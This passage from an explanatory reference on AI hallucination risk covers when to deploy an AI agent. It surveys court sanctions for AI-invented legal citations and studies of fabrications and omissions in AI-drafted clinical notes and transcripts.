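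Two systems with the same average loss can differ in how many of their losses occur at once. A company might survive 20 bad contracts spread over ten years but not 20 signed in the same month. Twenty analysts will usually make different mistakes, but a model that misreads one format of accounts may misread it in every memo. NIST uses the term "algorithmic monocultures" for widespread reliance on one model, which can make many decisions fail together.

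The savings and the losses may also go to different people. If the company keeps the £180,000 and its suppliers or customers bear the extra errors, the overall gain goes only to the company. NIST notes that any claim of harm presumes a baseline, and that harm is clearest when somebody is worse off than they would have been without any AI system. A good average doesn't compensate that person, so a decision-maker should list who gains and who loses before adding up the figures.

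### Four decisions

The decision should apply to a task rather than a model, because the same model may be safe for one part of a memo and dangerous for another. The conditions below, which are this reference's own proposal, combine the severity grades with the calculations above.

| Decision | Main condition | Example from the Orvane purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Use freely | The worst credible result is slight, and the system is worth using even if every invention escapes | Suggesting questions for a meeting with Orvane |
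| Use with a named check | A named person can catch this kind of error, and the company can afford the errors that remain | Summarising Orvane's revenue, which an accountant compares with the filed accounts |
| Restrict to certain tasks | Some tasks fail both conditions above, and the company can keep the system away from them | Writing the memo except for the sanctions line |
| Do not use | A critical or unaffordable error could escape, or checking would cost more than the system saves | Approving payments to Orvane without a person's signature |

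Free use is safe only while the text stays in the task it was approved for. If an employee copies a suggested question such as "Why did Orvane lose its largest customer in 2023?" into the memo, readers may assume that Orvane did lose the customer. The question then needs the same check as the rest of the memo.

For a named check, the company should record in writing who the reviewer is, which source they will check against and how much time they have, because a statement such as "a manager will review the output" specifies none of these. It should also measure the escape probability before anyone relies on the check, and subtract the reviewer's wages from the expected savings.

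Instructing the agent is not enough to enforce a restriction, because the agent may write "no sanctions match found" anyway. The company could have the screening software fill in that line directly and block the memo if the software returns no result. If nobody can separate the safe tasks from the dangerous ones in advance, the restriction won't work, and the company has to choose between checking everything and not using the agent at all.

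The company is also right to refuse the system if it couldn't survive being wrong about an important risk that nobody can estimate. It can then run a trial in which the agent writes memos alongside the analysts and nobody acts on the agent's version, and decide again with real figures. Contracts and laws can also rule out a use, whatever its expected loss. In the Deloitte case, for example, the client had approved AI only for analysing computer code.

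A named check is rarely suitable for critical claims unless it repeats the work. Reading the sanctions line and finding it plausible doesn't verify it. Someone has to run the search, which makes the agent's line unnecessary.

### What current guidance asks for

NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, contains a long list of suggested actions, and several of them correspond to parts of this decision. It recommends that organisations:

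- set minimum performance thresholds and review them as part of a "go/no-go" decision before deployment;
- avoid drawing conclusions about a system from narrow or anecdotal tests;
- verify the sources and citations in its outputs, both before deployment and afterwards;
- write down which risks they can't measure, and why;
- prepare a plan to halt a system whose risk is unacceptable, with specific criteria for switching it off.

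The profile also lists four responses to a high-priority risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. Requiring a named check mitigates the risk, restricting or refusing use avoids it, and allowing unrestricted use accepts it. Transferring it usually means insurance or a contract that makes someone else pay. This may protect the company's finances, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a person who acts on an invented claim.

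NIST doesn't say what the minimum thresholds should be. This is defensible in a document for every industry, because an error rate that is tolerable for hotel descriptions would be reckless for drug doses. But an organisation can therefore follow the profile with a very weak threshold. It has to base its thresholds on its own estimates of loss, and the people who would bear the loss should have a say in them.

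The profile supplements NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary and under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. These changes need not affect the method of weighing probability against consequences.

More recent guidance is closer to expected loss. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide that encourages organisations to quantify technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. An expected loss in pounds covers only the financial terms. Mission and reputational effects need their own entries, because converting a hospital's reputation into money usually adds another guess.

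### When to decide again

An assessment applies to a particular system, task and set of checks, and a change to any of them can make it out of date. The company should reassess when:

- the provider updates the model, or the company switches to another;
- someone changes the instructions, the search tool or the documents the system can read;
- employees start using it for a new task or a new kind of client;
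- reviewers leave, take on more work or lose access to a source;
- a serious invention escapes, or somebody catches one only by luck.

NIST similarly recommends reassessing a model after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), after adding a retrieval system, and before any use that the first tests didn't cover. It also suggests setting up warning systems that detect when people start using a model in a new field, and keeping a record of errors and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they show how an invented output got through most of the checks, without anyone being harmed.

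Small changes to a model's instructions can make its output riskier. In *Beyond Accuracy: Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Hallucinated Medical Advice*, the score for risky medical language rose substantially when prompts explicitly invited advice on managing a condition. The models were small and old by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones. But a clinic that adds "suggest next steps" to its instructions has changed the task and should test the model again.

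The new test has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. Suppose an update raises System A's rate of severe inventions from 1% to 2%, which adds £50,000 to the expected loss. In a test of 100 memos, the company would expect two severe inventions instead of one, but it would have about a 40% chance of seeing one or none. With 300 memos, it would expect six instead of three, but it would still have about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer.

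A better method is to keep a set of difficult documents on which earlier versions made severe errors, add new ones regularly, and run both the old and new versions on all of them. Errors are more common in these documents, so a smaller test can reveal a change. But the results don't measure the everyday error rate, and they may make the new version look better than it is if every document was chosen because the old version failed on it. The company should therefore also check a random sample of ordinary memos and keep the old version available until both tests are complete.

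## Invented authorities in legal work

Legal filings are the best public record of invented outputs that reached people they could harm, because judges publish their reasons and describe what the documents said. The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for authorities (earlier decisions and laws that support an argument) and filed a brief citing decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and every judge named on an invented opinion.

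The judge attached one of those opinions to his own decision as an exhibit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, both imported its full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within a few days.

### How many cases there are

Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The list also includes a few decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases a month earlier (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations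 Tracker*).

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's list on 12 October, when it had 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries for American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain, so a lawyer's presence on the list doesn't mean they were punished.

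The number of cases logged worldwide each quarter has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

He may be right about the tools. If lawyers used AI more over those months, the error rate fell even faster than the count. But the list records only errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, so the count would also fall if inventions became harder to notice or judges grew tired of describing them. The list can't provide an error rate either, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers and litigants wrote with AI.

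### Three kinds of invented authority

Charlotin described three main problems to MPR News for *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning* (2025): the cited case may not exist, the case may be real but the quotation from it invented, or the citation may be correct but the case may not support the argument. His list labels the errors in each filing, and the mix of errors varies widely between filings.

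In a 2025 New York court decision, defendants already facing a sanctions motion over fake citations opposed it with a brief that contained more fake citations. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a consumer credit case, a federal appeals court found invented quotations throughout a reply brief.

| Filing | Non-existent cases | Invented quotations | Other false statements about law or facts |
|---|---|---|---|
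| *Mata* (2023) | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| New York brief (2025), by the plaintiff's count | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| *Fletcher* reply brief (2025) | None listed | 16 | 5 |

Three filings don't establish a trend, but Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, observed that false quotations and false statements about real cases now often replace fake cases. The first row also depends on how the authorities are counted. Charlotin's entry labels ten authorities in *Mata* as fabricated but describes "at least six" non-existent decisions, and Elrod counts seven.

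False accounts of what real cases decided are the hardest to catch. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case isn't in the database, and can search a real opinion for a quotation almost as fast, but checking what a case decided requires reading and understanding it. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a citation to a real but misdescribed case will pass a check in KeyCite, Westlaw's citation checker, and that a quick skim may even confirm that the case concerns a related area of law.

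The *Fletcher* brief cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a decision that reversed sanctions against a lawyer under a particular statute. *Lewis* is a real decision about sanctions under that statute, but it upheld them. A reviewer who checked only the name, court, page and subject would have found nothing wrong.

This kind of error may also mislead a court most. A judge who believed a non-existent case might still reach the right result if the brief stated the law correctly, but one who believed the brief's account of *Lewis* would be wrong about the law. However, a model can also invent a case that fits the client's facts perfectly, and a judge who trusted it could go badly wrong. UNC Law Library notes that at least one judge has cited fake cases. Still, a non-existent case is less likely to go unnoticed until the judgment, because the simplest check is whether the case exists.

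*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how a correction can make an error harder to find. The defendants pointed out that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations, and the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day. According to Vice Chancellor Will (2026), the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. Readers could have found the original error by searching for the quoted words, but the corrected brief had no quotations to search for.

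Invention can be hard to distinguish from ordinary advocacy. Lawyers stretched precedents long before they had AI, and two competent readers can disagree about how far a decision goes. In *Leiske*, the lawyer insisted that his authorities were real and supported his arguments. A fair test is to ask for the passage that supports the claim. An optimistic reading of an identifiable paragraph is not an invention. But Will found that one cited case, on the use of company money for personal benefit, did not contain the brief's principle about the financial interests of fiduciaries at all, so attributing the principle to that case was an invention.

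### What courts punish

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, as far as a reasonable inquiry can establish, its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. State courts have similar rules. Courts therefore first consider the lawyer's failure to check, and they treat the model's limitations as common knowledge. The number of invented authorities has little effect on the penalty.

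Both sides in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* cited nonexistent cases to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees. His lead lawyer cited two invented cases in a brief drafted with a program called First Drafts. The city's lead lawyer cited four, which came from research software she described as built for states other than Mississippi. Her firm's policy required her to verify the software's results.

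In June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case. She barred the two lead lawyers from the district for two years and fined Withers's lawyer $2,500 and the city's $3,500. The other two were local lawyers who had signed without reading the citations. They hadn't used AI or known it was used, but the judge fined them $1,000 each.

Courts differ on how severely to treat a lawyer who only signs a brief. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach over AI-generated citations but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

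Repetition increases the penalty more than the number of errors does. In February 2026 a New York federal judge entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue LLC, the defendant in a trademark case, after its lawyer had filed false citations on three occasions. In her order, quoted in Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026), she wrote that he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes". According to the National Law Review, neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had stopped him, and he also faced an award of the opponent's fees.

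A New York foreclosure appeal followed a similar pattern with a milder result. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lawyer's opening brief cited six non-existent cases. After the other side noticed, he called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases. In his reply brief, he admitted "a serious error" but added still more, bringing the total to 23. The court fined him $5,000 for the AI-generated briefs and $2,500 for a frivolous appeal (New York Appellate Digest, 2026).

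Candour affects the penalty as much as repetition does. The lawyer in *Fletcher* first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the false quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked directly, and then said it had merely helped to organise her arguments. Elrod fined her $2,500 and wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided that June, another appeals court fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Vaquill quotes a similar remark from that decision about how an early admission might have helped them.

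Rewarding candour makes sense because a prompt admission stops a court from relying on the error. But the fines are small. Suppose checking a brief takes a lawyer four hours at $300 an hour, for a total cost of $1,200. The median payment of $3,000 would outweigh that cost only if courts caught and fined more than 40% of unchecked briefs. Suspension, lost clients and a published decision naming the lawyer are probably much stronger deterrents.

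### Who else pays

Courts base sanctions on the lawyer's conduct, so a sanction is a poor measure of harm. Affable Avenue lost its case because of its lawyer's conduct. In *Withers*, the court couldn't rule on the city's request to end the case without a trial, cancelled the trial set for March, and gave both sides 60 days to find new lawyers. The judge accepted that this could cause hardship but held that the seriousness of the misconduct outweighed it. Both clients suffered delay and expense because of citations they hadn't written.

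When a brief contains invented authorities, the opposing side pays for the checking. In *Leiske*, the defendants' lawyers had to find the errors in the original brief and then go through the "corrected" one. An award of costs compensates opponents for this work, but a fine may not, since the fines in *Fletcher* and *Withers* went to the courts. In a Massachusetts insurance case, a judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The largest sum in Vaquill's count of American lawyers' cases is $110,204.38, but such figures can combine fees with penalties.

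Sometimes a filing with fake citations changes nothing for the client. The plaintiffs in *Leiske* won their fee dispute, as Brinsa notes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, but their lawyer still had to pay $2,500 himself. In *Withers*, the city's lawyer argued that her legal propositions were correct even though the cases were fake. The judge gave her no credit and quoted an Alabama court that had called this "a stroke of pure luck". Refusing credit is right for deterrence, because otherwise a lawyer who felt sure of the law would have less reason to check the citations. But someone grading the harm should consider whether the legal proposition was correct, since a correct rule with a fake citation is less likely to produce a wrong judgment.

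### How reliable the research tools are

Several companies sell tools that search a database of real cases before the model answers, which should make citations to non-existent cases rarer. Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford published *Hallucination-Free?*, the best-known test of such tools, in 2025. They put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. An answer counted as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so a tool could cite only real cases and still do badly. UNC Law Library gives the hallucination rates as 17% to 33%.

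The researchers ran the test in 2024, so its rates are no guide to the current versions. Court records are newer but contain no rates. In Vaquill's count, 117 of the American lawyers' entries name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These numbers partly reflect how many people use each tool, but they do show that lawyers still need to check the output of specialised products. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

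A law firm can get a more useful figure by asking its tool questions its lawyers have already researched, then reading every case the tool cites and counting the three kinds of error separately.

### What the rules now require

The American Bar Association issued its first ethical guidance on generative AI in 2024. According to MPR News, the association warned that a lawyer who relies on a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification" could breach the duty of competence. Senior lawyers must also set clear policies on permitted use. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, which is sensible but leaves each firm to decide how much is enough.

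Courts have been stricter about filings. Will held in *Leiske* that a lawyer can't meet the duty of reasonable inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of an AI search tool. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed without verifying the authorities himself. The firm escaped a penalty because it had a review policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Under the attribution tests, this is a deployment failure by a person who knew the risk and had a suitable check available.

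Florida's Supreme Court went further in May 2026 by amending the state's rules to require filings to include verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". Other courts and judges require lawyers to disclose AI use, and a few have restricted it.

In 2024, the federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* had considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked the text. Many of the 13 public comments called the rule unnecessary because existing rules required accuracy, and the court dropped it. Two years later, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse but still thought the existing rules were enough.

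The case against special certificates is that a lawyer who signs a filing without checking it will sign a certificate just as easily. But a certificate that names a specific task is harder to misunderstand than a general duty of reasonable inquiry. Florida's approach seems better than a disclosure rule because it applies to every filing and doesn't depend on anyone admitting to AI use. Its wording could be clearer, since a hurried lawyer might think "accurately cited" covers only names and page numbers, and not whether the filing describes the case correctly. A firm can prevent that mistake by requiring someone to mark the supporting passage in every cited opinion.

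The duty continues after filing. Vaquill quotes the decision in *Lnu* as requiring a lawyer who learns of an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose its source. Deleting the fake cases isn't enough. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), an Oregon federal court treated a "correction" that left the unsupported statements of law in place as a cover-up.

### Grading one brief before and after filing

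The severity of an invented authority changes when the document leaves the office. The table below applies the four severity levels to one example, the brief for Withers that cited two non-existent cases. The first three rows are hypothetical, and the last describes what happened.

| Stage | Who acts on the invented cases | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft | The lawyer decides which arguments to develop | She wastes a day on an argument with no authority behind it | Moderate |
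| Filed and withdrawn the next day | The city's lawyers start to prepare a reply | They lose a few hours, and she pays for them | Moderate |
| Filed and believed | The judge wrongly lets the claim continue | The city pays for a trial it should have avoided, and an appeal would be slow and expensive | Serious |
| Filed and discovered by the court | The judge cancels the trial and removes the lawyers | Both clients have to hire new lawyers and wait months longer | Serious |

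The draft gets a lower grade because nobody outside the office relies on it yet, not because the lawyer might check it later. If she would file it unchecked, as she did here, it gets the same grade as the filed brief from the start.

Severity assumes that a reader believes the invention. In the last row, that reader is the lawyer, who believed it and signed the filing before the judge rejected it. Anyone who grades a draft filing should therefore consider the consequences both if the court is fooled and if it isn't.

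A false account of a real case would also be serious in this dispute over legal fees, and it could stay hidden for longer. It wouldn't be critical, because nobody's liberty is at stake. In a criminal appeal or an immigration case, someone could lose their liberty, so somebody has to read every cited opinion before filing, even if that takes longer than writing the brief without AI.

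## Invented content in clinical notes and transcripts

Usually only the clinician who signs a clinical note checks it, whereas a lawyer has good reason to look up the citations in an opponent's brief. The next doctor or nurse will treat the note as a record of what happened. Many clinics now draft notes with an ambient scribe, a product that records the consultation, transcribes it with speech-recognition software, and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a note. The clinician then edits and signs the note. Both the speech-recognition software and the language model can add something nobody said.

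### A test of 12,999 sentences

The most detailed evidence on the note-writing step comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments on 25 consultations each, using a different prompt or workflow each time. Most of the transcripts came from mock GP consultations that Moramarco and colleagues also used. The resulting 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences.

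Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared every sentence in the notes with the transcript, and a clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled their disagreements. The doctors also checked 49,590 transcript sentences for relevant information missing from the notes. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.

They found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%), of which 84 were major.

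| Type | What the note did | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Added information that the transcript doesn't contain | 82 |
| Negation | Denied a clinically relevant fact | 56 |
| Contextual | Mixed up unrelated topics | 33 |
| Causality | Gave a cause for a condition that nobody had stated | 20 |

"Fabrication" here covers any unsupported addition. Asgari and colleagues were most concerned about the negations, which mostly appeared in the plan, the part of a note that tells patients and the clinician's colleagues what to do next. Someone who wasn't at the consultation may be unable to tell which version is true.

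The paper gives the share of major hallucinations as 21% in the plan, 10.5% in the assessment and 5.2% in the symptoms. These percentages match whole numbers of sentences (40, 20 and 10) only if they are shares of all 191 hallucinations. If so, nearly half of the 84 major hallucinations were in the plan.

The 1.47% is an average over very different set-ups, so it is not the error rate of any particular product. In one experiment, the model had to break the transcript into separate facts before writing the note. The 25 notes from that experiment contained 54 hallucinations, 25 of them major, so one set-up out of 18 produced 28% of all the hallucinations. The 450 notes also seem to include 25 that clinicians wrote and a set in which the model revised notes that already contained errors.

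### Omissions against hallucinations

Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but a smaller share of them were major.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That is true of an individual error, but the notes contained 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A clinic that drafted 100 such notes a day would have about 19 major hallucinations and 64 major omissions to correct, so working only on hallucinations would leave most of the major errors in place. These counts don't show that omissions could have done more damage in total, because "major" covers everything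 from a changed follow-up test to a fatal drug error.

Omissions are probably also harder to notice. A doctor can question an invented sentence when reading the note, but has to remember what the patient said to catch a missing one. The two kinds of error also occur in different parts of the note. Only 10% of the major omissions concerned the plan or the information given to the patient, while 55% concerned the current problem and 35% the patient's medical history, medication, family or social circumstances. A hurried doctor who checked only the plan, and caught every error there, would find about 40 major hallucinations and 29 major omissions, or 19% of all the major errors. Fixed headings for allergies and current medication help doctors notice omissions, because a blank under a heading is visible.

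### The harm table and the risk matrix

Asgari and colleagues graded the major errors on a scale modelled on safety assessments for medical devices. The scale combines the harm to a patient with the number of patients affected.

| Possible harm | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery | Major | Catastrophic |
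| Severe injury with early recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
| Minor injury without early recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor injury with early recovery, minor upset or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |

"Major" has a narrower meaning in this table than in the sentence labels. A sentence labelled major because it could change the patient's management might still count as minor here if the change would only lead to an unnecessary appointment.

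Every harm moves up one severity level when it affects several patients. A single note normally concerns one patient, so an isolated error can't rank above major even if the patient dies. A fault that recurs across notes, such as a template that always drops the word "not" before an allergy, can rank as catastrophic. A hospital should therefore grade recurring faults as well as individual sentences.

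The scale has five likelihood bands, based on how often an error occurs in a set of 25 examples:

- very low: under 1%
- low: 1–10%
- medium: 10–60%
- high: 60–90%
- very high: over 90%

A risk matrix then combines the likelihood band with the level of harm. Suppose one note in 25 contains a wrong instruction for the patient to stop taking a blood thinner. The likelihood is 4%, which is low, and the harm is major because the patient could have a fatal stroke. If a new prompt makes the error rarer, the likelihood may drop to "very low", but the harm remains major.

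A sample of 25 notes is too small to show that an error is very unlikely, which would take about 300. Even if none of the 25 contains the error, its true rate could be about 11%, which is in the medium band. The matrix also has the general flaws of risk matrices, and because it grades the draft, it doesn't reflect how likely the clinician is to catch the error.

### Better prompts and the comparison with doctors

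Changing the prompt greatly reduced omissions. An early prompt included the warning that every decision was "life or death and must be 100% accurate". A later one replaced this warning with detailed rules, such as recording important negative findings and listing each medicine with its dose and frequency. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. In another series, which produced notes in a fixed format for electronic records, major omissions fell from 61 to 0, while total hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. The drop from 61 is too large to be chance, but the small changes in hallucinations could easily be. The researchers compared prompts on the same consultations, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

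Members of the company's clinical team also wrote notes from the transcripts. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. The comparison is useful because the same scheme applied to both sets of notes, although doctors don't normally write notes from a transcript.

Asgari and colleagues describe their best results as "sub-human clinical error rates". Their human baseline, about one error and four omissions per note, comes from the earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues. The best fixed-format prompt averaged 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note, including minor ones. These figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier study counted incorrect statements and this one counted sentences. The company also picked its two best set-ups after seeing all the results. The claim needs a new test on consultations that nobody used to improve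 the prompts.

An independent team should run that test, because everyone who wrote the paper worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the original prompts, and two of them scored the harm. All the AI notes came from one model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now very old.

### Emergency department summaries

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the doctors' notes from 100 real visits to a San Francisco emergency department and asked for discharge summaries. Two emergency medicine residents reviewed each summary and found hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. A third of the summaries had no errors.

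The hospital had blanked out parts of the notes to protect patients' identities, and in 15 of the 48 hallucinations listed, the model filled a blank with something plausible. One of these, the most dangerous hallucination in the study, attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the actual diagnosis was migraine. A hospital using its own complete records wouldn't have these blanks, but it may have other gaps. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18% of cases when the supporting image was missing.

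Many other hallucinations were follow-up advice that wasn't in the original note. In 11 cases the model added details of specialist appointments that nobody had arranged, and in seven it added warnings about when to return to hospital. Williams and colleagues note that such advice was often appropriate for the patient. When they excluded filled-in blanks and follow-up advice, the share of summaries without errors rose from 33% to 47%.

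Whether to exclude the advice depends on what the summary is for. In a discharge summary, "Return if the headache gets worse" may be sound advice, but it also implies that somebody told the patient so, and a GP who believes this won't repeat the warning. If nobody did, the sentence is an invented claim that something was done, like the sanctions search in the Orvane memo.

A senior emergency physician scored the potential harm of every GPT-4 error from 0 to 7. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, the opposite of the pattern in the consultation notes. The routine advice probably accounts for much of the difference, since harmless additions lower the average for hallucinations. Hallucinations are not always worse than omissions, since two of the three most harmful errors were omissions. One of them left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response.

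### Scribes in routine use

The best recent data from real consultations come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

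| Error | Drafts affected | Drafts scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

An accidental inclusion was real information from the visit that the scribe misplaced or attributed to the wrong person. In one error in the pilot, the scribe listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Such errors would mislead a reader of the note as much as pure inventions, so someone using the broader definition of hallucination might put the rate as high as 21%.

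Serious hallucinations slightly outnumbered serious omissions in this pilot. But the doctors rated their own consultations from memory, typically about four hours later, and could easily have missed an omission because they had forgotten the same detail. They had also volunteered for the pilot and rated fewer notes than the organisers requested.

Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error scored 4 or 5. One included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan, and another recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the pilot's drafts had an error this serious.

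We don't know how many of those errors reached the medical record. The scribe's vendor had editing data for 960 notes, and doctors had signed 14.9% of them without changing a word. Many of these may have needed no changes, since 68% of the rated drafts had no reported problem. An edited note can still be unsafe, because a doctor can tidy the wording and miss a wrong dose. *From authoring to editing* points out that published studies of scribes mostly measure time and workload, and don't show whether clinicians review the drafts or are good at it.

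In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff at an outpatient service had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they were frequent. The invented details included drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status. The 47% is a share of staff, so it doesn't measure how many notes were wrong. By contrast, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes hallucinations as infrequent, based on clinicians' audits of their own notes.

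*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic whose AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Nobody is likely to act on either error. The clinic also once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described a history of cancer. That error is far more dangerous because it reads like something a doctor would write.

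In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians reviewed summaries of 30 Dutch discharge letters. The medication section had the most hallucinations, and the clinicians agreed least about what was correct there. That section therefore needs particular care, and a pharmacist or doctor can compare it with the prescribing record.

### Why reported rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%

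*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The paper attributes this range to task difficulty and evaluation methods.

The lowest figure, 1.47%, is the rate per sentence in the consultation notes, which averaged 29 sentences each. Measuring the share of notes with at least one hallucination instead removes much of the gap with the 42% for emergency department summaries. If the 191 hallucinations occurred independently within each set-up, that share would be about 31%. It could not exceed 36%, because 54 of the hallucinations were in the same 25 notes.

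Definitions account for some of the remaining difference. Williams and colleagues counted a statement that contradicted the doctor's note as an inaccuracy, not a hallucination, and found inaccuracies in 10% of GPT-4's summaries. Many of the 56 negations in the consultation notes would have counted as inaccuracies under that definition. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, also say that inconsistent definitions make rates hard to compare. Only five of the 21 sources in their review were empirical studies.

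*Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in only 2 of 100 clinical summaries but left something out of 25. The tasks differed, so the drop from 42% to 2% doesn't measure progress, but the result suggests that omissions can be common even when hallucinations are rare.

| Study | Task | Unit | Hallucinations | Omissions |
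|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes from transcripts | Sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Scribe drafts from live visits | Note | 11.5% | 18% |
| Williams and colleagues | Summaries of emergency notes | Summary | 42% | 47% |
| Grolleau and colleagues | Clinical summaries | Summary | 2% | 25% |

### Words that nobody spoke

All the sentence checks on the consultation notes compared the notes with the transcript. If speech-recognition software invents a symptom and the language model copies it into the note, a reviewer with only the transcript will mark the sentence as correct. Finding the error requires the recording or someone who remembers the conversation.

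The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38%, or roughly 50 clips, were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied a false authority. These categories grade the text, not its consequences in a medical record. The later severity grades in HALAS came from earnings calls, not clinical speech.

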